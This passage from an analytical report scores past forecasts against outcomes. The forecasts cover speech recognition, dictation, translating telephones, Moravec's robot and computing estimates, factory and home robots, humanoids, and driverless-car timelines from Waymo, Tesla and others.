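Moore's second extrapolation concerned training data. *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and Human Listeners* (Moore, 2003) used another group's results for a system that transcribed broadcast news. In one series, the error rate fell from 26.4% with 8 hours of training speech to 21.0% with 140 hours. The decline was roughly linear in the logarithm of the hours, at a little over four percentage points for each tenfold increase in data. At that rate, reaching zero would take almost five more tenfold increases, to roughly 10 million hours. Other series gave lower totals, down to 600,000 hours.

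Moore estimated that a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech, and that a recogniser trained on the same amount would still get 10–20% of words wrong. He concluded that collecting more data was not a satisfactory way to reach human performance, and that the field needed methods that learned more from each hour.

The standard Whisper model learned from about 660,000 hours of speech (over 75 years), and the version that beat human listeners learned from about 4.4 million hours (over 500 years). Those amounts fall inside Moore's ranges, although his ranges were for error rates near zero, which no system has reached. His figures seemed absurd in 2003, when researchers were asking for 5,000 hours. Twenty years later, the internet could supply the amounts he had calculated, and computers were cheap enough to process them.

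The change of method surprised the researchers more. In 2003 nearly every recogniser relied on hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of hidden states, each standing for a piece of a sound. The program finds the chain that most probably produced the recording. Fred Jelinek of IBM, who did much to establish the approach, wrote in 1996 that these models were quite probably like the wheel or the building crane, "perfect machines for their tasks". In the 2003 survey, 41% said that most systems would never abandon them, and 47% said the same of n-grams, which predict the next word from the few words before it.

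Speech recognition systems first used neural networks only to judge which sound each moment of a recording contained, and relied on a hidden Markov model to put the sounds in order. Later systems, such as Whisper, use a single network to turn audio into text. This had become the usual design by 2026, at least 14 years earlier than the median forecast of 2040 made in 2003. Moore's 2009 survey found no link between respondents' optimism and how long they had worked on speech.

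The two errors are related, because anyone who expected hidden Markov models to last would also expect accuracy to keep rising at the slow rate those models allowed, and so would predict parity in the 2030s.

### Captions, dictation and translating telephones

The 2003 survey borrowed several statements from the books of Kurzweil, who founded speech-recognition companies, so his forecasts can usefully be compared with the researchers'. His books predicted that most text would be created by speech by 2009 and that translating telephones would arrive in the 2000s. The researchers' median dates were 2100 and 2030, respectively. Kurzweil reasoned from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that the price and capacity of information technology follow smooth exponential trends.

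Kurzweil was closer on translating telephones. Microsoft began offering Skype Translator, which translates video calls as people speak, in late 2014, five years after the end of Kurzweil's decade and 16 years before the researchers' date. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he says that phone apps for spoken translation had become popular by December 2009, though he admits that none was on sale that June. But Moore's statement described a telephone call, not an app on a phone that two people pass back and forth. Translation of calls between ordinary phones took longer. Samsung added it to its phone app in 2024, and Apple followed in 2025.

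The researchers seem to have set a higher standard than the statement's wording required. In 2015, when anyone could already download Skype Translator, their median forecast was 2035, and in 2021 it was 2034. They may have been thinking of reliable translation, or of a service that most people use.

The forecast for captions is also hard to score. YouTube introduced automatic captions in 2009 and opened them to all its users in March 2010, the median year given by the 1997 respondents. But the statement was about television, where captions must also fit the screen, keep pace with the picture and identify who is speaking. In 2026 some live programmes carry fully automatic captions, while others still employ a captioner who types the words or repeats them clearly to a speech recogniser, so for television the forecast is still at least partly unmet 16 years after its median date.

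Kurzweil's forecast for dictation was wrong, since most people still type most of their text. In 2010 he scored the prediction twice because he had made it in two chapters of the same book, and he marked one version "partially correct" and the other "wrong". He thought it might plausibly come true within ten years, but it did not.

A 2016 Stanford study found that speech recognition was faster than typing on a phone. By then, most new computers had included dictation for years, since Microsoft built it into Windows Vista in January 2007. The 1997 respondents had expected most new computers to include it in 2000, so they were seven years too early. Many of them had also said in the discussion that dictation would become available, but that they didn't know how many people would choose to use it.

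People have ordinary reasons for not using speech recognition. At 99% accuracy, a dictated message of 500 words still contains five errors, and finding them takes time. Offices and trains are bad places to talk to a computer, and a 2016 survey in Moore's timeline found that only 3% of iPhone owners were comfortable using Siri in public. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, Moore and Marxer's earlier paper on the first four surveys, quotes a respondent's point that users often lack the skill to form clear and precise sentences aloud. Most of these obstacles are integration bottlenecks, but regulators and builders cannot remove them.

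In February 2008, Bill Gates of Microsoft expected that within five years people would do more internet searches by speech than by typing. People still type most searches, 13 years after that five-year period ended.

### Airline booking and the web

In 1997 the researchers expected voice booking over the telephone to become the normal way to reserve a flight by 2007, but it never did. Recognition errors may explain why it did not catch on in the first few years. Recognisers improved greatly after 2011, but the forecast still did not come true because travellers had learned to book on the web.

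Between 2009 and 2015, the share of surveyed researchers who thought machines would never match a human transcriber fell from 19% to 4%, while the share who thought voice booking would never become the norm rose from 37% to 41%. Respondents in 2015 explained that websites suited the task better. A screen can show twenty flights with their prices and times at once, but a voice system has to read them out.

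Only 5% answered "never" in 2021, but that was one person out of 21.

Demand for the talking computer went elsewhere, so this isn't well described as a longer deployment lag, in which people still want the machine but something holds it up. In 1997 the better comparison for the talking computer was with whatever else might do the phone agent's job by 2007, though a forecaster would naturally have compared it with the agent. There was already evidence of an alternative, since Travelocity and Expedia had both started selling flights online in 1996.

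Other forecasts in the surveys may be going the same way. People can now have a language model write a whole email from a short typed request, so they have less reason to dictate it. Conversely, some travellers may start booking by talking to an assistant on their phone, and a generous scorer would then count the 1997 statement as true, though decades late.

### Call centres and clinics

Voice systems did spread where organisations chose them and callers had no say. People at the 1997 workshop predicted this for automated phone menus, because firms wanted to cut costs and might not give callers an alternative. They were right about the motive but expected adoption too early. Their median forecast for when most phone menus would accept speech was 2002, but a 2012 survey of contact centres in Moore's timeline found that only 18% of those with automated menus used speech recognition. Callers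 disliked speech systems. In a worldwide survey from 2009, 40% said they avoided them whenever possible, and only 25% would be happy to use one again.

Voice agents built on language models can handle a much freer conversation. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with either a human recruiter or a voice agent. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups. Applicants interviewed by the agent received 12% more job offers and were 18% more likely to start work. When the researchers offered a choice, 78% chose the agent. However, a job interview follows a script, and the applicant wants to cooperate.

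In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing a voice bot. The staff's union said that call volumes were rising, and in August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that it had misjudged whether it needed the staff. The bank did deploy the bot, but it had overestimated how much work the bot would take over.

Medicine adopted dictation software early because doctors already dictated their notes for someone else to type, but early results were poor. Moore's timeline cites a 2011 study of breast-imaging reports, which found that those made with speech recognition were eight times as likely to contain major errors as those transcribed by a typist. That year, hospitals in Leeds planned to cut around 90 of their 370 full-time medical secretary jobs as they brought in a £1.9 million speech recognition system. By 2013 the project was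 in serious trouble after complaints from patients.

The newer products, known as AI scribes, listen to the whole consultation and draft the note, so the doctor no longer dictates. The Permanente Medical Group in California reported in 2025 that 7,260 of its doctors had used one in more than 2.5 million visits and saved an estimated 15,800 hours, which is only about 22 seconds a visit. In a randomised trial of 238 doctors at UCLA Health, published the same year, one scribe cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 10% compared with doctors who had none, and a second made no significant difference. The savings may be small partly because doctors still have to read and correct the draft.

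### Scoring the forecasts

The table gives the signed error of each forecast.

| Forecast | Date | Event | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, 1997: accuracy of a human transcriber | 2020 | Microsoft matches transcribers on Switchboard, 2017 | −3 |
| Survey, 2009: the same | 2035 | The same | −18 |
| Huang, 2016: the same | By 2019 | The same | −2 |
| Survey, 2003: most systems abandon hidden Markov models | 2040 | Done by 2026 at the latest | −14 or more |
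| Survey, 2003: translating telephones | 2030 | Skype Translator, 2014 | −16 |
| Kurzweil: translating telephones | By 2009 | Skype Translator, 2014 | +5 |
| Survey, 1997: dictation on most new computers | 2000 | Windows Vista, 2007 | +7 |
| Survey, 1997: flights booked by voice | 2007 | Not yet | At least +19 |
| Kurzweil: most text by speech | 2009 | Not yet | At least +17 |
| Gates, 2008: most searches by speech | 2013 | Not yet | At least +13 |

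Whether a forecast was too early or too late depended mostly on what it was about. The survey dates were too late for machines' skill at recognizing speech, but too early for dictation on computers and voice booking. Kurzweil and Gates also predicted everyday use too early, because they reasoned from what the technology would be able to do.

The 1997 forecast for transcription is the hardest to score. If parity means understanding non-native speakers in noisy rooms as well as a person does, it has not clearly been reached, and the error is at least +6 instead of −3. By that definition, the 2009 median of 2035 could still be right.

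## Robots in homes, factories and warehouses

Moravec published every step of his reasoning about robots and repeated the calculation for some thirty years, so his forecasts are the clearest example on record of extrapolating from computing power. He had practical reasons to count computer instructions. Around 1980, a camera-guided cart he had programmed at Stanford took five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles because its computer took so long to analyse each picture.

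### From the retina to the brain

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, which biologists understood well and which did similar work to robot vision programs. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million patches of the image roughly ten times a second, or 10 million detections a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

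He checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that share, and a tenth or a hundredth would have seemed just as plausible.

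In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg doubted Moravec's method of scaling up from the retina to the brain. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would make Moravec's estimate 10 to 100 times too high. (Sandberg wrote "too small", but his figures imply an overestimate.) Sandberg also estimated that 10^16 signals pass between columns of cells in the cortex each second, a figure 100 times higher than Moravec's. Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, because evolution would have packed as much useful computation as possible into a given space, however many cells that took. A hundredfold error in either direction moves the forecast date by only seven to thirteen years.

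Moravec's target was a machine costing about $1,000, because he thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what a person could do. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000), he estimated that the personal computers of 1999 were a million times too weak. Closing that gap takes about 20 doublings, which is 20 years at one doubling a year or 30 years at one every 18 months, so he expected it to close in two or three decades.

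The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether AI would improve at the pace of hardware. Moravec's evidence came from chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they expected computing speed to limit progress there, and had chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge. Steady progress in chess was therefore poor evidence about common sense. Moravec answered that human intuition needs enormous amounts of both computing power and stored knowledge, but that computing power determined the pace of progress. Today's language models support both views, because they needed a vast store of human writing, and learning from it took far more computing than anyone had in 1998.

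### Why his date moved

In 2004 Moravec set out how his own expectations had changed.

| When | Brain's needs, operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
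| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

His first estimate compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and in the 1990s he changed to scaling by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

Moravec's forecast date moved 46 years later, mostly because he lowered the budget. Going from about $3 billion to $1,000 is a factor of 3 million, or between 21 and 22 doublings, and the hundredfold rise in his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain adds fewer than seven. The total is about 28 doublings, or 42 years at 18 months each. His view of the price trend changed little, but in 1974 he assumed that a government would pay for an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, and none did. Extrapolating compute therefore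 requires forecasting spending as well as prices.

### The hardware date

Moravec's hardware forecasts were very good. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations a second before 2010. Virginia Tech reached that speed in 2004 by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million.

His later target was 10^14 operations a second for $1,000 in the 2020s. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card that does about 1.05 × 10^14 ordinary operations a second. It cost $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars, so the forecast's signed error is about zero.

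However, Moravec had measured ordinary processors, which are still far slower than Nvidia's card. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who also commented on the 1998 paper, thought specialised chips might reach the necessary speed first, and Moravec answered that their advantage might be fleeting. Moravec also thought a brain-sized program would need 100 million megabytes of memory, about 3,000 times the card's 32,000. He had assumed that memory and speed would keep growing together, as they had since the 1940s.

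Moravec was also wrong about the software. In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), he listed neural networks among the fads that produce simple demonstrations but bog down on real problems. He expected engineers to write advanced AI as a set of custom modules. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave that year, reports that he thinks AI is broadly on the track he predicted, but that neural networks surprised him. He had worked down the corridor from Hinton in the 1980s and had not taken the idea seriously.

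### 2010 or 2028?

People disagree about when Moravec expected machines to match humans. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec say in 1988 that strong AI will arrive "in 2010 or thereabouts". Readers objected that a passage in *Mind Children* is headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which implies 2028, and that Moravec gave 2010 only as the date by which a $10 million supercomputer would have the necessary computing power.

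The later date fits Moravec's other writing much better. In a 1991 essay, he predicted that robots able to reason like people would arrive between 2030 and 2040. In a 1995 Wired interview, archived in Elon University's collection of old predictions, he said that by around 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. One argument for 2010 is that a supercomputer is enough to run a human-level program, but Moravec thought nobody would use one for that. If he meant 2010, his signed error is at least +16 years for a machine that can do everything a person can. If he meant 2028 or 2040, it is too early to score his forecast.

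### Chores by 2010

In 1999 Moravec predicted that by 2010 there would be mobile robots the size of people, with roughly the mental abilities of a lizard, that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He thought 5,000 MIPS would be enough. In *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003), he raised the estimate to 10,000 MIPS and moved the date to 2020.

| Chore | What households had by 2026 | Signed error against 2010 |
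|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming, in any form | The Roomba, from 2002 | −8 |
| Vacuuming as Moravec described it, with a map of the home and a dock that empties the dust | Sold from about 2018 | +8 |
| Dusting | No robot in routine use | At least +16 |
| Delivering packages | Wheeled robots in some towns, which people load and unload | At least +16 |
| Taking out the garbage | No robot in routine use | At least +16 |

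Robot vacuums arrived early because they needed less computing than Moravec had allowed for. The first Roomba had an eight-bit chip and a few hundred bytes of memory. It made no map, and covered the floor by driving in spirals, following walls and turning away from whatever it hit. Brooks, who co-founded its maker, iRobot, had noticed in the 1980s that insects manage far more than his robots did with very little brainpower, according to a profile in The New York Times. He looked for a way to do the task with hardly any computing, whereas Moravec waited for more powerful computers. Moravec said in 2026 that the Roborock he owns was the first robot vacuum to live up to what he had hoped for in the 1980s.

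Robots did not go on to do the other chores, though the computing power arrived. An ordinary personal computer in 2010 could do well over 10,000 MIPS. In 2025 Nvidia began selling a computer for robots, at about $3,500, that does about 2,000 trillion very simple operations a second. Loosely compared, that is more than Moravec estimated for a whole human brain. Either he badly underestimated the computing that housework takes, or something else was missing, which until recently was mostly a way to teach robots to handle unfamiliar objects.

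Mistakes also do more harm in other chores than in vacuuming. A vacuum that gets stuck under the sofa harms nobody, and it will clean the patch it missed on the next day's run. A robot that drops one plate in a hundred is worse than no robot. When Moravec sold robots to industry, customers rejected machines that had worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or rolled over someone's foot. He concluded that a robot had to go six months between mistakes.

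He also expected sales of robot vacuums to fund their successors and attract competitors, leading to robots with arms for dusting, scrubbing and picking things up. Brooks counts 55 million cleaning robots from iRobot, his old company, in real homes. But iRobot sold little besides floor cleaners, and it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Its founder Colin Angle mainly blamed Chinese competition, according to Fortune. In the same year, Roborock began selling the first well-known vacuum with an arm, which can lift a sock.

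### Warehouses and factories

In warehouses, robots needed much less intelligence, because owners could change the building. A cart that follows a wire buried in the floor doesn't have to recognise anything, and 1950s electronics could steer it. In 1954 a driverless electric cart began pulling loads around a grocery warehouse in South Carolina. By 2003 about 100,000 self-guided vehicles were working in industry, and most of them followed buried wires. The wires could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and fixed the routes, so they suited only large sites that rarely changed.

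Robots for offices and hospitals, whose owners would not dig up the floor, did much worse. The most successful, Bell & Howell's Mailmobile, delivered office mail by following a line of fluorescent paint, and about 3,000 were sold in 25 years. In the 1980s several small firms built robots that navigated by sonar and beacons. Moravec reports that these robots often cost over $50,000 and needed an expert to install them, and that all the firms gradually went out of business.

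Amazon went much further in rebuilding its warehouses for robots. In 2012 it bought Kiva Systems, whose flat robots drive under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker. Markers on the floor show the robots where they are, and fences keep people out, so almost nothing unexpected happens. Amazon announced its millionth robot in 2025. For years it left the hardest step, picking one item out of a full bin, almost entirely to people. In 2019 Scott Anderson, who ran robotics in its warehouses, said full automation was at least ten years away, which nobody can confirm until 2029.

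Factories work on the same principle. A conveyor brings each part to the same spot, an arm repeats one motion, and a fence keeps people away. The equipment and programming around the arm often cost more than the arm, which is an obstacle to deployment, but a factory that makes the same car for years can spread that cost over hundreds of thousands of units.

Forecasters still overestimated how quickly factories would buy robots. In 1983 the economists Allan Hunt and Timothy Hunt, writing partly to calm fears of mass unemployment, predicted that the United States would have 50,000 to 100,000 industrial robots by 1990. Theirs was a cautious forecast for the time, but the country had only about 40,000 in 1990. Carmakers, the main customers, found the machines hard to use. General Motors' new Hamtramck plant in Detroit became notorious for robots that sprayed paint on each other, and robot orders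 fell in the second half of the decade.

In July 2011 Terry Gou, the head of Foxconn, which assembles iPhones and employed about a million people, said the company would go from 10,000 robots to 300,000 the next year and a million within three years. Factories around the world installed about 166,000 robots in 2011 and had roughly 1.15 million in all, so Foxconn would have needed about twice the world's annual output every year. In 2016 it had a little over 40,000 of its own robots at work in China. Phone models change every year, and a worker can learn a new one in days, while engineers must redesign and reprogram a robot's workstation. China's whole electrical and electronics industry installed 96,400 robots in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), and at that rate would take more than ten years to install a million.

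Factory robots have nevertheless spread steadily. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, counts 5 million at the end of 2025. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 354,000 of them in China. The United States installed almost 38,500, nearly as many as it had in total in 1990. The federation expects installations to grow by nearly 8% a year, to 806,000 by 2029. The number of robots in use took almost seven years to double, whereas computing per dollar doubled in one or two years in Moravec's data, so computing price trends were a poor guide to how fast factories would buy robots.

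### Humanoids at work

A robot with legs, arms and hands could in principle use the stairs, doors and tools that people use, without its owner having to rebuild anything. Since 2021, companies have used this argument to promise rapid deployment. Musk announced Tesla's humanoid, later named Optimus, in August 2021. The table lists his main dates beside the two factory forecasts.

| Forecast | Date | What happened | Signed error |
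|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt, 1983: at least 50,000 robots in US industry | 1990 | Reached in about 1993 | About +3 |
| The same, upper figure of 100,000 | 1990 | Reached in about 2002 | About +12 |
| Gou, 2011: a million robots at Foxconn | 2014 | Not reached | At least +12 |
| Musk, 2021: a prototype of Optimus | 2022 | Shown in September 2022 | 0 |
| Musk, 2022: Optimus in production | 2023 | Still in development in January 2026 | At least +3 |
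| Musk, 2024: a thousand or more working at Tesla | 2025 | Not doing significant work by January 2026 | At least +1 |

Musk was right about the prototype but wrong about its use, as forecasters were with dictation and voice booking. The research firm Omdia estimated that makers worldwide shipped only about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, one for every 46 industrial robots installed. Many went to laboratories, schools and shows.

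The best evidence for the optimists comes from a few real jobs. Figure, a Californian company, reported that its robots had worked at BMW's plant in South Carolina for most of 2025 and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours. That is about 31 working weeks for one person, on a single task, but it was real production. Hyundai has since announced that it will put Atlas, the humanoid made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, into its Georgia car factory from 2028, starting with repetitive and high-risk work and moving to more complex assembly by 2030, according to Shimabukuro (2026). Because Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, it has an interest in announcing such plans, but it is also well placed to know what the robot can do.

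The main evidence against humanoid robots is that they are slow. In January 2026 the Chinese maker UBTech said that its humanoids were 30% to 50% as productive as people at jobs such as stacking boxes. A robot at half speed can still be profitable if it works two or three shifts and rarely needs help, so this objection is weaker than it looks. In a Fortune headline that month, executives said robots were "close to figuring out door handles", although a human shape was supposed to make tasks such as opening doors easy.

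Safety is a separate obstacle. Factory machines have an emergency stop, which normally cuts the power. This stops a wheeled cart or an arm with brakes, but a two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its motors, so without power it falls, perhaps onto the person who pressed the button. The danger grows quickly with size. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much and has its weight twice as high, so its fall releases sixteen times the energy. Small humanoids dancing among spectators are therefore little evidence that full-size ones are safe. Brooks advised people in 2025 to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot.

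Engineers could let a two-legged robot kneel before an emergency stop cuts its power, but kneeling takes time, and safety then depends on software that may have caused the emergency. They could give the robot wheels and a heavy base, but then it could not climb stairs. Or they could keep people away from it, as Agility Robotics did when it put its Digit robot to work moving boxes in a Georgia warehouse. That works, but the owner must again rebuild the workplace around the machine. Standards bodies are drafting rules for robots that must balance. Until those rules exist, difficulty getting certified may hold back humanoids more than lack of skill does.

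### Robots that enter the home

Brooks made dated forecasts about home robots on 1 January 2018, all in the no-earlier-than form. Brooks reviewed them in mid-2026.

| Robot | Not before | His view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finds its way around almost any US home, with steps and clutter | Laboratory demonstration 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No demonstration yet, and the product dates are "in real danger" |
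| Helps elderly people physically with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| Carries a package from the van to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration 2025, deployment 2028 | No plausible demonstration |

None of these dates has proved too late, and the delivery forecast deserves some credit because others were more optimistic. In 2019 Ford and Agility released a film of a humanoid climbing out of a van and leaving a parcel on a doorstep. Brooks calls such films "humanoid theater" and says that the homes in them are movie sets with wide, clear walkways. He also thinks he was too optimistic about elder care, because he had expected governments to fund the basic research as populations aged. He has marked the two 2028 deployment dates as correct 18 months early because he has seen no real progress in eight of the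 ten years. Marking a forecast early is reasonable for a robot that washes people, but riskier where laboratory results might suddenly improve.

Some evidence suggests that Brooks has been too severe about the home. In 2025 Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, showed wheeled robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in real houses that were not in their training data. The robots were slow, sometimes failed and did not climb stairs, so they do not meet his definition. But buyers do not require everything in that definition. The Roomba cannot climb stairs either, and tens of millions have been sold. A robot that worked only on one floor of a fairly tidy home could be a successful product without making Brooks's forecast wrong.

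Robot makers disagree about how soon humanoids will work in homes. The Norwegian-American firm 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for Neo, a $20,000 home humanoid, and promised the first deliveries for 2026. For chores Neo hasn't learned, an employee can guide it remotely through its cameras, with the owner's permission. Buyers therefore pay partly for remote assistance, and must let a stranger see into their home to use it. Boston Dynamics, which has worked on walking robots for longer than almost any other company, is much less hopeful. Its chief strategy officer, Marc Theermann, said in Longreads' *Kicking Robots* (2025) that he was not sure the company even believed in home humanoids "in the foreseeable future".

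Even if robots worked equally well in homes and factories, they would cost less per hour of work in factories. A $20,000 robot that does an hour of housework a day for five years costs about $11 an hour, before repairs and electricity. The same robot working two eight-hour shifts, 250 days a year, over the same five years costs $1 an hour.

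## Driverless cars and the dates that developers and analysts gave

Expensive sensors earn back their cost much sooner in a taxi that works all day than in a family car, just as robots earn back theirs sooner in factories than in homes. *In Two Years, There Could Be 10 Million Self-Driving Cars* (Stanford Magazine, 2018) cites a transport researcher who says that a private car is parked about 95% of the time. Yet the companies that gave dates in the 2010s were mostly talking about cars that people would buy.

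### Levels of automation

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the car steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over while it stays within its operating domain, meaning the places, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to drive. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person can.

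The system in Tesla owners' cars is Level 2, and Waymo's taxis are Level 4. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2018 that Level 5 would never exist. Forecasters often promised "self-driving cars" without naming a level, and Agrawal and colleagues had to infer the level from context.

### The review of 67 timelines

Agrawal and colleagues searched for studies and reports published between 1990 and September 2022 and found 100 articles that gave dates for automated passenger cars. Most of these only repeated someone else's date. The team traced the dates to their originals, which left 67 timelines from 43 sources.

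The 27 timelines for when people could buy or use an automated car had a median of about six years from publication. For company statements collected from newspapers and press releases, the median was 4.5 years for private cars and 3.5 years for taxis and deliveries. The company medians are rougher because that sample was not exhaustive.

Forecasters also came to expect a shorter deployment lag. Between 1967 and 1997, they expected cars to drive themselves on specially equipped highways. Their median forecast was 7.5 years until the technology worked and 29.5 years until commercial use, a gap of 22 years. In the later studies, nearly all from after 2010, the medians were 5.5 and 6 years. The technology and commercial-use dates came from different people, so the half-year difference is not anyone's estimate of the lag, but it suggests that few of them allowed for one. Moving the equipment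 from the road into the car had removed the most visible reason to expect a long wait.

Most forecasts of market share put automated vehicles at 10–25% of all vehicles by 2030. The United States has roughly 290 million vehicles, so 10% would be 29 million. Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 4,000 in October 2026. Growing from 4,000 to 29 million by the end of 2030 would take almost 13 doublings, or one every four months.

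The review concluded that no forecast date for mass deployment had been met. It lists 36 company forecasts and marks 23 of them as missed by September 2022. At least one of those marks looks too harsh. In 2015 Mark Fields, then head of Ford, expected that by 2020 someone in the industry, not necessarily Ford, would have self-driving cars working in defined areas. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020.

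Eight more of the dates have passed since the review. The table scores each company on its own actions, except for Continental, a parts supplier whose forecast was for the whole industry.

| Forecast | Date | Position in December 2026 | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2012: driverless cars on sale | 2022 | None on sale for private use | At least +4 |
| Motional, 2020: automated taxis with Lyft in major US cities | 2023 | Rides with safety drivers in Las Vegas, then a pause in 2024 | At least +3 |
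| Pony.ai, 2021: factory production of its fleet | 2023 | Production began in 2025 | +2 |
| Aurora, 2019: automated taxis on the road | 2024 | Aurora turned to trucks instead | At least +2 |
| Continental, 2016: automated driving on motorways | 2025 | Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 system from 2022 | −3 |
| Nissan, 2016: driverless cars on sale | 2025 | None on sale | At least +1 |
| Honda, 2017: Level 4 cars ready for production | 2025 | None on sale | At least +1 |
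| Renault-Nissan, 2017: driverless taxis | 2025 | Other companies run them | At least +1 |

Only Continental's forecast came true, and only narrowly. The Mercedes system worked on certain motorways and at first only in slow traffic. Mercedes left it out of the revised S-Class in 2026, reportedly because too few customers wanted it. Some forecasts that the review had already marked as missed came true late. Mercedes had promised Level 3 for 2020 and delivered it two years later, and BMW had promised it for 2021 and delivered it in 2024. Four of the 36 dates have not yet passed. GM, Hyundai and Uber gave 2030, and an entry for the taxi company Zoox puts the necessary technology 20 to 30 years away, or 2042 at the earliest. Zoox has since begun charging passengers for driverless rides, so that forecast was 16 years too pessimistic, unless it referred to cars that can drive everywhere.

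### Chris Urmson: a target, then narrower forecasts

Urmson led the Google project that became Waymo. In 2014 he predicted that his son would never need a driver's licence, because self-driving cars would be everywhere when the boy reached driving age in 2019. In a TED talk the next year he said his team was committed to making this happen, so the prediction was more a target than an inference. He also argued in the talk that carmakers would not reach driverless cars by gradually improving driver assistance, just as nobody learns to fly by practising jumps, but this argument did not address the date.

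By March 2016 Urmson was allowing for delay, telling an audience in Texas that the wait might be three years in some places and thirty in others because companies would start where the roads and weather were easy. In 2019, as head of Aurora, he said that thousands of automated vehicles might be on the road by 2024. Waymo had about 700 cars in 2024 and passed 2,000 in 2025, so his signed error for the United States was +1 year.

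The 2014 and 2019 forecasts both looked five years ahead. The first has an error of at least +7 years because it required driverless cars to be everywhere, whereas the second required only a few thousand vehicles, in places their owners chose.

### Elon Musk: the date that moves

Musk has given a date for self-driving Teslas almost every year since 2013. The table shows some of these forecasts.

| Forecast | Date | What happened | Signed error |
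|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015: complete autonomy | 2017 | Not yet | At least +9 |
| June 2016: the technology within two years, and regulators a year later | 2019 | Not yet | At least +7 |
| April 2019: over a million robotaxis | 2020 | About 2,000 registered in Texas by December 2026 | At least +6 |
| January 2021: cars drive more reliably than people | 2021 | Owners must still supervise | At least +5 |
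| January 2025: paid unsupervised service in Austin | June 2025 | Opened that month with a monitor in each car, and without one in some cars from January 2026 | 0 or +1 |
| July 2025: taxis for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Austin and the San Francisco area only | At least +1 |
| January 2026: a quarter to half of the United States | End of 2026 | Parts of eight metropolitan areas in two states | Not yet due |

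In October 2026 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). Tesla's predicted date for a car that drives itself has slipped by about nine and a half years in just under eleven years.

Axios' *Tesla says it will roll out robotaxis in U.S. next year* (2019) quotes Musk as saying, in support of his forecast, that every Tesla then in production had all the equipment for full self-driving and that "all you need to do is improve the software". He was extrapolating capability and treating the hardware as finished. Tesla has since acknowledged that cars with Hardware 3, the computer it unveiled the day he said this, cannot drive unsupervised. In October 2026, shareholders asked when owners of those cars would get a free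 upgrade, and the company skipped the question.

Elon Musk understood the problem of rare failures. In 2017 he said that nobody should sleep in a car that crashes one time in a thousand, yet he predicted that people would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years. Fortune (2025) reports that in January 2025 he told investors the standard had to be very high because any accident with an autonomous car makes worldwide headlines.

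Musk often named regulators as the main uncertainty, and his 2016 forecast allowed an extra year for them. Texas is a good test of this explanation because a 2017 state law let companies run cars with nobody at the wheel and without a special permit. Tesla still carried no paying passengers in Austin until 2025, so for Texas, Musk was mostly wrong about when the cars would be capable, rather than how long deployment would take afterward.

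Elon Musk's date for letting owners rent out their own cars as taxis has also slipped. In 2019 it was 2020. In January 2025 he hoped for 2026, comparing the cars to homes on Airbnb. *Elon Musk says Tesla will start adding vehicles it doesn’t directly own* (Mathews, 2025) reports that he repeated that date in July. Tesla now says 2027.

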